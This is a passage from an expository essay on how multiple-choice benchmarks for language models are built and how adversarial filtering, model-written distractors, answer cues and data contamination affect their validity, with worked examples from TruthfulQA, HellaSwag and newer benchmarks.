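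| GPT-3 175B, no prompt | 0.275 | 0.315 | 0.240 | 0.075 |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.578 | 0.017 |
| GPT-3 6.7B, standard prompt | 0.236 | 0.258 | 0.217 | 0.041 |
| GPT-J 6B, standard prompt | 0.261 | 0.287 | 0.238 | 0.049 |

The target model lost 14 points, the largest drop among the 19 combinations that Lin and colleagues tested. The 13 other models scored on average only 2.5 points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones.

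The penalty depends largely on the combination of model and prompt. Without a prompt, the same GPT-3 lost about half as much, and with the "helpful" prompt, which warned it about myths, it lost less than 2 points. But the second result overstates the difference, because the helpful prompt led GPT-3 to decline many questions, and a refusal counts as true whether or not the question was filtered. The result without a prompt is more reliable, and it suggests that some of the penalty remains when the same model is prompted differently.

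GPT-3, the target model, scored above zero on the filtered questions because the filter dropped only those that the model consistently got right. A question that GPT-3 usually answered correctly could stay, and GPT-3 could well answer it truthfully in the final scoring.

The filter probably also affected the ranking. On all 817 questions, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored higher than the largest one, but on the 380 unfiltered questions the largest scored higher, at 0.284 against 0.258. That difference is about ten questions, so it could be luck. Still, the filter probably accounts for at least part of the last drop in GPT-3's scores as model size increases.

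Filtering does not explain the whole decline, because the largest GPT-3 model also scored below the smallest on the unfiltered questions (0.284 against 0.378), as did the largest GPT-Neo/J model (0.287 against 0.384).

These estimates may also reflect differences in subject or style, because Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions later, with GPT-3's earlier answers in mind. The smallest GPT-3 lost 9 points on the filtered questions even though they weren't filtered against it, so a model can show a large loss without being the target. But the unfiltered questions may be unusually hard for the largest GPT-3, in which case the true penalty is larger than 14 points. To measure the penalty properly, a benchmark builder would have to split one batch of questions at random and filter only one half.

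### Filtering against a pool of models

Phang and colleagues suggested filtering against several models at once to reduce the penalty for any single target, though they expected this to require far more resources and to leave the problem of contested items unsolved.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, used a pool of seven models. One half of their suite consists of questions from Taiwan's national examinations, and the other half, TW-Formosa-Bench, covers everyday life in Taiwan. They filtered only the second half for difficulty:

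1. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, drafted four-option questions from passages in a community-written collection of 924 articles.
2. A second model checked that the passage supported the key. It rejected 256 of 2,939 items.
3. Other checks removed questions that made no sense without the passage, and text with mainland Chinese wording or characters.
4. A program shuffled the options, because gpt-oss-120b had put the key first 84% of the time.
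5. The seven models answered the remaining 2,665 items. The builders dropped the 969 that all seven solved and kept the other 1,696.

The rule in the last step is much milder than filtering against one model. Every member of the pool solved all 969 of the dropped items, so each loses exactly 969 correct answers and no wrong ones. Its new score is

(number correct out of 2,665 − 969) ÷ 1,696.

Subtracting one number from every model's total and dividing every result by another cannot change the models' order, but here it widens the gaps between them. Mistral-Large went from 83.9% to 74.6% and Llama-3.3-70B from 66.2% to 46.9%, so the gap between them grew from about 18 points to 28. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that judge conversations, likewise drops every item that all the models get right or all get wrong, because such items carry no information about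 which models are better.

For A and B, the rule drops the 580 items that both solve. Each model solves 120 of the remaining 420, or 29%, so they are still tied. A stricter pool rule keeps only the items that every model fails, which leaves 180 items on which both models score 0%. Humanity's Last Exam applied the stricter rule to its exact-match questions.

The mild rule can still favour models outside the pool. It keeps every item that A or B got wrong, but removes the items that both solved, including some that C got wrong. If C solves 60% of items whether or not the others do, it scores 60% on the remaining 420, twice the score of A or B. A pool of two very different models therefore gives outsiders a large advantage. The advantage shrinks when outsiders also solve nearly all the items that the whole pool solves.

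Huang and colleagues tested for this by leaving out one model at a time, choosing items with the other six, and scoring the omitted model. They report results for six of the seven models. The last column of the table gives each model's score on the published test, whose items were chosen with that model in the pool.

| Model left out | Score on all 2,665 | Items kept | Score when left out | Mean of the other six | Score when in the pool |
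|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 1,679 | 75.4% | 54.7% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 1,633 | 61.3% | 56.2% | 59.0% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 1,643 | 56.1% | 57.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 1,599 | 56.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 1,622 | 54.2% | 57.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 1,505 | 52.9% | 54.7% | 46.9% |

The ranking stayed the same, except that Nemotron and Gemma-3-27B, which were nearly tied, changed places by 0.2 points. The bottom four models in the table scored within 3 points of the others' mean, and the two strongest scored above it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the selection has almost no bias for mid-ranked models.

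Comparing each model's scores with and without it in the filtering pool gives a less favourable result. All six scored higher when left out, by between 0.8 points for Mistral-Large and 6 points for Llama. The number of items kept explains why the gains differ. Leaving Llama out reduces the test from 1,696 items to 1,505, so 191 items are in the published test only because Llama failed them. Only 17 are there because of Mistral-Large alone. The weaker a model is compared with the rest of the pool, the more points it tends to lose by being included.

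A score close to the pool's mean can hide this effect. On all 2,665 items, Llama scored about 8 points below the average of the other six models. When it was left out of the pool, it scored less than 2 points below them, even though this filter normally widens gaps. Much of that apparent recovery comes from being left out of the pool.

A model that had no part in the selection shows a smaller advantage. Qwen3.8-27B scored 72.0% on all 2,665 items, about 2 points below Gemma-4-31B, and the two tied at 59.0% on the published test. Its scores imply that it failed about 50 of the 969 dropped items, equal to 3 points on the published test. That is close to the random error in its score, which Huang and colleagues estimate at a little over 2 points either way.

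Filtering against a pool of seven models reduced the penalty to a few points for most of them, whereas A lost every mark when it was the only target. A few points can still change the order of models with similar scores, so a leaderboard should show which models were in the pool. These results are for models available in August 2026, and newer ones soon outscored the whole pool.

### The advantage of having written the test

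A model that writes test questions may gain from it, which is the opposite of the target's penalty. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each pair of languages, and all three then translated every text. The measure of bias is

the model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests.

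A model that always comes first on its own test and second on the others' has a bias of 1 − 2 = −1, so a negative bias means that the model ranks higher on its own test.

An independent program scored the translations, so a model could not benefit from marking its own work. For translation into English from four less widely used languages, the average bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. When each model also judged the translations of its own texts, the average bias grew to −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55. The first set of figures is more relevant to multiple-choice tests, because they are scored against a fixed answer key rather than by a judge.

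Xu and colleagues trace the bias to patterns in each model's writing. Each model's texts on different topics resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, compared with none of Claude's. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. For all three models, the bias was weaker with the most varied quarter of their texts than with the least varied quarter.

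The bias almost disappeared when the models wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba. This suggests that the bias is a smaller problem for English benchmarks, but they may still have it. In a separate test of chat responses, which the models also judged, Gemini's bias was −0.02 with English prompts and −0.39 with Bemba prompts, while GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 with both.

RankJudge is closer to a multiple-choice test. Each item has two conversations, one of which contains a planted flaw. The model under test has to pick the better conversation, find the turn with the flaw and classify the flaw as one of seven types. The answer is fixed before any model is tested on the item. GPT-5.5 wrote the published items and came second of 21 models.

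Tang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a second set in the same way. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models, including several from the same two developers, stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The second set had only 107 usable items, so the exact places are uncertain, but chance probably doesn't explain why both writers moved in the expected directions while the other models barely moved. If this pattern is general, leaving the writer out of a ranking removes most of the bias, but leaving out the model a filter targets does not help other models that share its errors.

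A model that writes multiple-choice distractors may not gain as much. GPT-4-Turbo showed no benefit from having written those in MMLU-Pro. TW-Formosa-Bench allows a rough check on gpt-oss-120b, which drafted some of its items. Huang and colleagues mark that model's score on their leaderboard as having a self-advantage. On a sample of the examination questions, which people wrote, gpt-oss-120b scored 77.1% and Gemma-3-27B 66.7%. On the 2,665 items that gpt-oss-120b had drafted, it scored 69.3% and Gemma 70.1%. These scores show no sign of a large advantage, though a small one could have gone unnoticed because the two halves test different knowledge.

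A model that wrote the distractors could even be at a disadvantage in tests that score it by the probability it gives to each option's text, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own wording, and some of the wrong answers use that wording. A benchmark builder can check the direction of the bias by having a second model write distractors for a sample of the items and seeing whether either model's rank changes.

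## What each kind of wrong answer detects and misses

A test that treats every model fairly can still measure the wrong thing. A low score is meant to show that a model has the weakness under test, and a high score that it does not. But a model can also score low because the items are faulty, such as when a distractor is as good as the key. It can score high despite having the weakness if it finds the key through a shortcut or if the test omits the cases in which it would fail.

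### HellaSwag without its questions

HellaSwag is supposed to test common sense. The endings marked correct come from real text, and GPT wrote the wrong ones. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) checked 10,042 of its questions, a set many people use for testing. They told Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet which ending was marked correct and had it look for defects.

| Defect | All questions | From video captions | From WikiHow |
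|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical description | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Nonsensical key | 1.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Another ending as good as the key | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No plausible ending | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Wrong ending marked as the key | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

In about a fifth of the questions, a model with sound common sense could choose a good ending and be marked wrong. The nonsensical endings cause the opposite problem, because a model can rule them out without reading the description. HellaSwag's wrong endings are meant to be absurd, but Chizhov and colleagues argue that they should be absurd only as continuations of the description.

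These percentages are the judgements of one model, Claude, which had access to the correct answer and so may have judged the other endings more harshly. Chizhov and colleagues cite an earlier reviewer who read 300 questions and estimated that 36% contained errors.

Chizhov and colleagues provide better evidence, from an experiment that doesn't depend on Claude. They deleted the descriptions and had ten models choose among the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Memorisation is unlikely to be the main reason, because the models often repeated the same wrong choice, and a model that had memorised the answer key would have chosen correctly.

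A model can choose the same ending with or without using the description, so the 68% figure does not mean that the models ignored the description that often. OLMo 2 32B, an open model, chose the key on 87% of the questions with the description and 65% without it. It must therefore have chosen the key both times on at least 52% of the questions, even if it used the description whenever it had one. When OLMo was given the endings as a numbered list and wrote down its choice, it scored 86% with the description and 50% without.

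The scores without the description are more informative because they show how much of a HellaSwag score the endings can supply by themselves. OLMo scored 50% to 65% this way, while guessing would score 25%. All ten models also chose the correct ending without the description on the same 18% of the questions, which ten independent guessers would do on about one question in a million.

Chizhov and colleagues then built a corrected subset, GoldenSwag. They removed questions with defects in the description or the key, questions with ungrammatical wrong endings, and questions whose endings differed greatly in length. They also removed those that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the description. This left 1,525 questions, or 15% of the original set.

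On GoldenSwag, the larger models scored higher than before and the smaller ones lower, as would be expected if defects had been lowering good models' scores and cues had been raising weak models' scores. Without the description, the smaller models now scored below chance, partly because the same ten models' results had been used to choose which questions to remove.

### Cues that a filter leaves behind

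Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, ran a stronger check by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the key from the options alone. On unseen questions, it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. GoldenSwag's corrections had removed cues that models without this training respond to, but a trained model could still learn to tell the keys from the wrong endings.

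Authorship is a likely explanation, because in GoldenSwag the correct endings are still all real text and the wrong ones are all written by GPT. A model that learns to recognise GPT's writing can find the correct ending even if every ending is grammatical.

A filter can remove only the cues that its discriminator uses. Suppose that in 400 of 1,000 items the key is noticeably longer than the distractors, and that in 400 it contains a giveaway word. If the two cues occur independently, 160 items have both. A filter whose discriminator measures only length will remove the 400 items with longer keys. The discriminator will detect no cue in the remaining 600, but 240 of them (40%, the same share as before) still have the giveaway word.

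In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) found this with recent models and 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each question's options in eight random orders, without the question, and removed the items on which it chose the correct answer at least five times. From the options alone, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, slightly below chance, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

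Most other models gained little from the options. Ovcharov tested 18 models on the filtered items and corrected for any tendency to choose a particular answer position. Only four beat chance by more than about three percentage points. A builder who had checked the filtered test with almost any of the other 14 would have wrongly concluded that it was safe for GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 may have used legal knowledge rather than stylistic cues. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor changes "minor" to "various", which doesn't match the wording of the law. Someone who knows the code can reject that distractor without seeing the question. A high score on such items therefore doesn't show that the model can apply the law to the question, even if it reflects legal knowledge.

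The form of the options can affect whether they leak the answer. Ovcharov ran the same check on LEXam, a set of law questions with options such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question, and found no leak. Many distractors based on pupils' mistakes also can't be identified as wrong without the question, such as 2/5 as an answer to 1/2 + 1/3.

Rewriting the distractors in the judges' examination didn't stop the options from giving clues to the answer. Accuracy from the options alone fell to 16.8%, which is below chance, so a test-taker could do slightly better than chance by avoiding the option that looked best.

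When people write the keys and a model writes the distractors, the two can differ greatly in style. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found an extreme case in HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot false answers. The model-written false answers averaged 11.2 words, while the true ones averaged 2.3.

Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. Authorship could also explain much of the larger margin over guessing on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4-Turbo wrote six of the ten options in a typical MMLU-Pro question. If the classifier could rule out those six, and then did as well on the other four as it did on MMLU, it would score 39%. But MMLU-Pro also changed many of the questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new distractors.

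None of these experiments shows that a model uses the shortcut when it can also read the question, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. A high score from the options alone shows that a model could have earned marks without the intended skill. This weakens the inference that a model with a high score on the full questions has that skill, but does not prove it wrong.

### Skills that a filter removes

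Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a valid test of a task should cover all the skills the task requires. Adversarial filtering reduces this coverage because it removes most items on skills the target model has already mastered.

An invented reading test shows how large the effect can be:

| Skill | Items in the full test | Share the target solves | Items left after filtering |
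|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding negation | 500 | 95% | 25 |
| Arithmetic in a story | 300 | 60% | 120 |
| Working out who a pronoun refers to | 200 | 30% | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 71.5% | 285 |

Negation items make up half of the full test but only 9% of the filtered one. A new model that failed every negation item and solved everything else would score 50% on the full test and 91% on the filtered one, so its high filtered score would hide its inability to handle negation.

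The new model also makes 500 errors on the full test and the target makes 285, yet the new model scores 91 points higher on the filtered test. A developer can climb the leaderboard with a model that makes different errors from the target, even if it doesn't make fewer, because filtering has removed the items that would expose those errors. Bowman and Dahl warn of this kind of incentive.

A filtered test can't detect when a new model loses a skill that every current model has mastered. Questions on that skill are wasted effort only as long as each new model keeps it. Bowman and Dahl would keep a conventional benchmark for frequent use and hold occasional adversarial competitions alongside it. A low score on a filtered test is also hard to interpret. As they point out, anyone could take a model that makes errors and build a benchmark entirely from those errors, and the model would score zero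 on it.

People's choices can also narrow what a test covers. Bowman and Dahl say that experts who write test items may favour phenomena that researchers already study, whether or not they intend to. A list of known misconceptions similarly covers only errors somebody has noticed.

### The odd one out in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA shows that distractors based on real human beliefs can also give away the correct answer. One question in its original multiple-choice version asks what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. In five of the six options, you fall in the lake (two versions), drown, die or fall in love with yourself. The correct answer, that nothing happens, stands out even to someone who hasn't read the question.

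A test-taker can also eliminate options by logic. In a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", one option is smoking weed and another is smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing, and only one option can be correct, so the test-taker can rule out both.

A critic labelled 256 of the questions by hand to estimate how well these two tactics would work. Choosing the odd one out would score 73%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. A decision tree that applied both tactics and guessed from whichever group of remaining options was smaller could score 79.6% without seeing the question. That figure is theoretical and may be slightly too high, because someone else later pointed out a logical flaw in the elimination tactic. A working version, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the options, scored 66.6%. Both tactics failed on only 37 of the 256 questions.

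TruthfulQA's creators replied in January 2025 with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which explains how the shortcut arose. They wrote many of the false answers as paraphrases because they needed to recognise the different ways a model might word a myth in a free answer. In their own multiple-choice scoring, the model rated each option separately. Others later began showing models all the options at once, which lets a model compare them.

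The creators' new version has only two options, which match in form and length where possible. The same models' scores on the two versions were correlated, and nearly all the models scored higher on the new one. If the extra options had been helping models find the key, capable models should have scored higher on the old version. The creators concluded that models were not exploiting the shortcut much and that past results were probably valid.

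This is reasonable evidence against heavy use of the shortcut, but it could miss moderate use, because guessing is also easier with two options. Take the questions to which a model doesn't know the answer. On the new version it guesses half of them correctly. On the old version, if it solves a share *s* of them through the shortcut and guesses the rest, it gets

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.224.

The two are equal when *s* is about 0.36. A model could therefore use the shortcut on a third of the questions it doesn't know and still score higher on the new version. But the two sets of scores agree closely, which suggests that the shortcut had little effect on how models compared with one another.

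The creators also say that a low score can come from ignorance as well as from repeating myths, because a model needs both background knowledge and a tendency to tell the truth to do well. If developers trained all their models to be equally truthful, most of the remaining differences in score would reflect what the models know.

### Cues in the two-option version

The two-option version also has shortcuts. The classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone scored 83% on it, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy probably comes from knowledge, because many of the options are complete claims that a model can judge without seeing the question. For example, a model can recognise that water cannot be turned into wine.

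Namjoo and colleagues set out to measure only the part that has nothing to do with knowledge. They described each of the 1,580 answers in the 790 pairs by six features:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- how varied the words are

A simple statistical classifier using these six numbers distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. A quarter of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

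This cue comes partly from the choice of subject. If a question prompts people to repeat a myth, the true answer will often begin by denying it. A model that tends to say no could then score well without distinguishing myths from true claims. Changing the distractors would not fully solve this, so the builder would need to add questions to which the surprising answer is yes.

Namjoo and colleagues instead removed pairs until the six features were nearly useless. They give each pair the score

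sum over the features of (weight of the feature in the classifier × gap between the two answers),

counting a feature only if the gap runs in the same direction as in the data as a whole. Suppose that the negation count has a weight of 0.8 and that the true answer exceeds the false one by 1.5 units, in line with the general pattern. Suppose also that length has a weight of 0.1 and that its gap runs against the pattern. The pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and length adds nothing.

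The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats. It stops when the classifier rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one at most 53% of the time (chance is 50%). It then restores any pair that doesn't push the figure back above 53%. This left 476 pairs, on which the figure was 52.8%, down from 71.5% on the full set. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the smaller set as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915.

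The 476 pairs are balanced on six features, but a classifier that reads the words themselves may still find other shortcuts, as happened with GoldenSwag. The procedure also tends to remove pairs in which the true answer flatly denies the myth. If such pairs are more common in some subjects, the pruned test covers those subjects less well, much as Bowman and Dahl would predict.

### Both kinds of distractor in one test

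Comparisons between benchmarks can't separate the effect of the distractors from that of the questions. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) puts human-written and model-written distractors in the same items. Its benchmark, NEST, tests how well models that process video understand wordless exchanges between young children and adults. Some of the questions ask how one person responds to another's action. Each of these has a correct answer, one distractor written by an expert and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B. Qwen received five frames from the video, the question and notes that included the correct answer.

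Seventeen models gave 15,012 answers to 896 of these questions, and 7,645 were wrong. The expert's option drew 22.1% of the errors, compared with the 33.3% expected if the models had chosen at random among the three distractors. Qwen's options drew an average of 39.0% each, nearly 1.8 times the expert's share.

Qwen models showed no sign of avoiding options written by a model from the same family, since the expert's option drew 21.0% of their errors and 22.9% of other models' errors. Huynh and colleagues say that this does not rule out other kinds of family bias.

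The experiment compares distractors within mixed questions, so it doesn't show what would happen in a test with only one kind. It also doesn't establish that every distractor is wrong. Reviewers rejected or revised some distractors by hand, but nobody recorded how many of each kind.

The second caveat matters because models will also often choose an option that is partly right. Human raters scored 94% on a sample of 108 of these questions, so badly ambiguous options can't be common. But the expert's option may have been easier to dismiss. Without the video, the 17 models scored between 28.5% and 52.4% on the public questions of this type, compared with 25% for guessing, so the text alone gave some help. If the text more often ruled out the expert's option, models would choose that option less often for reasons unrelated to understanding the video.

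The expert's distractors are also not human-derived in the strict sense, because they describe responses that could have happened in the video rather than viewers' recorded mistakes. The result is evidence about who writes more tempting options, but it provides little evidence about whether models tend to choose answers that reflect common human errors.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of distractors. Their benchmark asks models to answer as a particular kind of writer would have between 1831 and 1930, and real texts from the period supply the correct answers. They used two methods to measure how often distractors beat models on 346 questions. In the first, a distractor wins if the model gives it a higher probability than the real text. In the second, the model writes its own answer, and a distractor wins if a separate judge model prefers it to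 that answer.

| Type of distractor | Wins on probability | Wins against the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Partly valid, according to human editors | 64% | 69% |
| Written by a language model | 55% | 35% |
| Written by a person | 39% | 24% |
| Taken from another real text | 37% | 20% |
| Taken from the same book | 28% | 24% |
| Negation of the correct answer | 17% | 44% |

Model-written distractors were more successful than human-written ones by both methods, as they were in NEST. But the most successful distractors were those that editors had marked in advance as partly valid, so choosing one of them is the weakest evidence of a failing. A model had written most of these.

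Style may explain some of the other wins. Underwood and colleagues note that models trained on recent text can assign a higher probability to modern wording than to authentic old prose. A distractor that a model wrote in 2026 could therefore score higher than the correct answer because it sounds modern, even if the model being tested understands the period well. The different types of distractor also appeared in different questions, so some of the gaps between types may come from the questions.

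How strong a negation appears as a distractor depends on the scoring method. Models rarely assigned the negation of a correct answer a higher probability than the answer itself, but the judge preferred the negation to the model's own attempt 44% of the time. A benchmark builder who selected distractors by probability alone would discard negations as too weak.

Underwood and colleagues also gave each model a choice between a poor answer it had written and the real text. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, chose the real text 71% to 84% of the time. A model can therefore recognise a correct answer that it would not have produced. A multiple-choice test will miss this failure to produce the answer, whatever the source of its distractors.

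### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

A clean experiment would keep the questions and correct answers the same and change only the source of the distractors. Each question would need wrong answers that people have actually given and wrong answers from models, with the origin of every option recorded. SciQ's human-written distractors, for example, come partly from a machine, because its crowd workers could adopt suggestions from a small program, as Zotos and colleagues note.

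One editor would then reword all the options, including the key, so that style no longer revealed their source. The two sets of distractors should match in length, use of negation and how common their subjects are in text. Experts who didn't know the sources would check that each distractor was wrong, and the experimenter would count how many they rejected from each source. The key would appear in every position equally often, because some models strongly favor one position. In Ovcharov's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B chose option A on 92% of the items. The experimenter would not test any model that had written or filtered an option.

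An experiment comparing the two kinds of distractor would need to present the same questions in two ways. Mixing both kinds in one item shows which attracts more errors, but a strong distractor can draw choices away from another that would have worked well without it. Using only human-derived distractors in some runs and only model-derived ones in others shows how each kind affects the score. Repeating the test with the questions hidden would show whether either set makes the correct answer easier to spot.

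Each model should also answer the questions in a separate run without options. Grading these free answers is now practical, since Chandak and colleagues found that recent models, when given the correct answer, can judge whether a free answer matches it about as reliably as people can. If the models that write 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 also choose 2/5 when it is an option, and the models that write 5/6 do not, then the distractor detects the error. If models that write 5/6 choose 2/5 as well, the distractor lowers their scores without revealing a weakness in adding fractions. If a model writes 1/6 but picks 5/6 from the list, the question has failed to detect its error.

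## How items built on human misconceptions age

An item built on a human error can become easy for models while people keep making the error. TruthfulQA, public since 2021, is the best-documented case.

### Four reasons why a myth stops working

Suppose an early model's answer is that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and a later model's answer is that nothing happens except that the glass breaks. The improvement could have several causes.

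The question and its answer key may have leaked into the later model's training data, in which case the model can repeat the answer without having changed in any other way.

Debunkings of the myth may have become common in the training data. Suppose the share of passages on broken mirrors that deny the superstition has risen from 40% to 55%, and the rest repeat it. That 15-point shift is enough to switch a model that always writes the most probable answer from always wrong to always right. The model is still imitating what people write, and it would repeat any myth that nobody has debunked.

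A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model through post-training, which uses examples of good answers and ratings. This training may reward truthful answers. If raters mark down superstitions, for example, the chat model may learn to reject them in general.

The model's general knowledge may also have improved. A model trained on accounts of experiments in which goldfish learned to respond to a signal may be able to reject the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory, even if its training data never mentions the myth.

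If a leak is the cause, the score doesn't measure the model's truthfulness. If post-training is the cause, the score reflects the change that TruthfulQA was meant to encourage. The table shows the results to expect from each cause when an examiner varies the test. The last column covers myths that arose after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

| Cause of the gain | Same myth, reworded | New myth of the same kind | Base model and its chat version | Myth that arose after the cutoff |
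|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item leaked | Gain shrinks | Gain disappears | Depends on which stage of training included the item | No gain |
| Debunkings became common | Gain remains | Gain only if people have debunked this myth too | Both gain | No gain |
| Post-training rewards truth | Gain remains | Gain remains if the model knows the facts | Only the chat version gains | The model may admit that it does not know |
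| Knowledge improved | Gain remains | Gain remains | Both gain | Gain only if older knowledge settles the question |

No single column separates all four causes, and several may operate at once. The predictions about leaks also turn out to be too simple.

### TruthfulQA's scores after 2021

The largest GPT-3 did worse on TruthfulQA than the smallest, a pattern known as inverse scaling. But within about six months of the benchmark's release, DeepMind's Gopher, OpenAI's InstructGPT and a model from Anthropic had all scored better at larger sizes. Post-training could explain the result for InstructGPT, which was GPT-3 with further training on people's judgements of its answers, but not for Gopher, which was a base model.

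By January 2025 the benchmark's creators had accepted that inverse scaling was gone. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* they write that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models, and that recent base models also seem to improve with size. They were less sure that this held for freely written answers without examples in the prompt, or for their new two-option version. The claim that inverse scaling has ended is therefore weakest for free answers, the original main task and the one in which it was first found.

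TruthfulQA's creators also compared base models with chat models that did equally well on standard tests such as MMLU. The base models scored substantially lower on TruthfulQA. Both greater knowledge and post-training therefore seem to have raised scores. Neither comparison isolates the effect of debunkings in the training text, which would also show up in base models. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to count how often each myth is repeated and how often it is denied in that text.

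It is hard to say how far scores have risen, because researchers have changed the format several times. At first, human judges marked the models' free answers, and later two versions of GPT-3 trained for the purpose marked them automatically. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers now rarely use this method, because OpenAI has withdrawn the model it depended on. Most papers, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, used multiple choice instead. In this respect the benchmark has aged because the model used to mark it was withdrawn, even though its questions have not changed.

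In January 2025, the creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the two-option version, though nobody had measured human performance on it. Other models, including all the open ones they tested, still had room to improve. In May 2026, Namjoo and colleagues found a much lower top score on a public leaderboard, 66.9% by Granite 3.3 8B, a small open model from IBM. A model that small would be unlikely to lead if the strongest systems of 2026 had all taken the test in the same format, so the score is better evidence of which developers still submit results than of what models can do.

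Researchers who study open models still use the free-answer task. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the unmodified model's answers were judged both true and informative on 61.1% of the 817 questions, nearly three times the best model's 21% in 2021. However, a model graded the answers, and rewording its instructions changed the score for the same answers by seven points.

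Large laboratories can now report results on newer tests. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a suite of four factuality benchmarks with 3,513 public examples and a private set, which the competition platform Kaggle holds and runs. Comparing public and private scores gives outsiders some check on leaks. TruthfulQA doesn't allow this comparison because all its questions are public.

### Whether the score now measures capability

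If the most capable models also score highest on TruthfulQA, it may have become another test of capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) makes this objection to safety benchmarks in general. It measured how closely benchmark scores follow general capability across dozens of chat models, and found a high correlation for many of the benchmarks. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. The paper adds that a low correlation would not by itself make a benchmark good.

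TruthfulQA's creators reply that the correlation results partly from post-training. Developers of the most capable models also train them to be truthful, so capability and truthfulness increase together. The test could still be useful if every model had become equally truthful, because developers may use it, or questions inspired by it, to guide that training. The creators also say they presented TruthfulQA only as a test of one narrow part of truthfulness.

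The comparison of base and chat models at equal capability supports this reply better than the argument about post-training does. Suppose a base model and a chat model both score 80% on MMLU, but the base model scores 50% on TruthfulQA and the chat model scores 70%. A difference in the knowledge MMLU measures can't explain the 20-point gap, so something else must affect TruthfulQA scores.

The 20-point gap between the two models need not reflect a general habit of telling the truth. If developers use TruthfulQA-like questions to guide post-training, as the benchmark's creators suggest they may, part of the gap could come from practice on this type of question. The benchmark's correlation with capability cannot reveal this, because the models are equally capable. Experiments with deliberate leaks suggest that such practice has a very large effect on TruthfulQA scores.

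### Leaks that researchers made

In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) deliberately contaminated open models. They trained each one on general instruction data mixed with some TruthfulQA items, with each leaked item appearing three times. They also trained a clean copy on the same number of examples with no test items. They tested both copies on the leaked items, paraphrases of those items, and TruthfulQA items that had not leaked. They repeated the procedure with MMLU.

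The table gives accuracy for the clean copy and then the contaminated one.

| Model | TruthfulQA, leaked | TruthfulQA, paraphrased | TruthfulQA, not leaked | MMLU, leaked | MMLU, not leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 28.7% → 97.6% | 24.9% → 97.1% | 26.9% → 86.1% | 45.1% → 89.2% | 40.6% → 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 55.5% → 97.6% | 53.1% → 95.2% | 57.2% → 88.5% | 67.0% → 90.5% | 67.3% → 74.4% |
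| Llama 3 | 47.4% → 98.6% | 46.7% → 98.1% | 45.2% → 92.8% | 57.6% → 92.1% | 54.9% → 66.9% |

Paraphrasing the questions hardly lowered the contaminated scores for any of the three models. The models had learned more than the exact wording, so a gain that survives paraphrasing can still come from a leak.

Leaking some items raised scores even on items that had not leaked, by 7 to 12 points on MMLU and by 31 to 59 points on TruthfulQA. The models can't have memorised answers that they never saw, so they must have learned something that TruthfulQA's items have in common.

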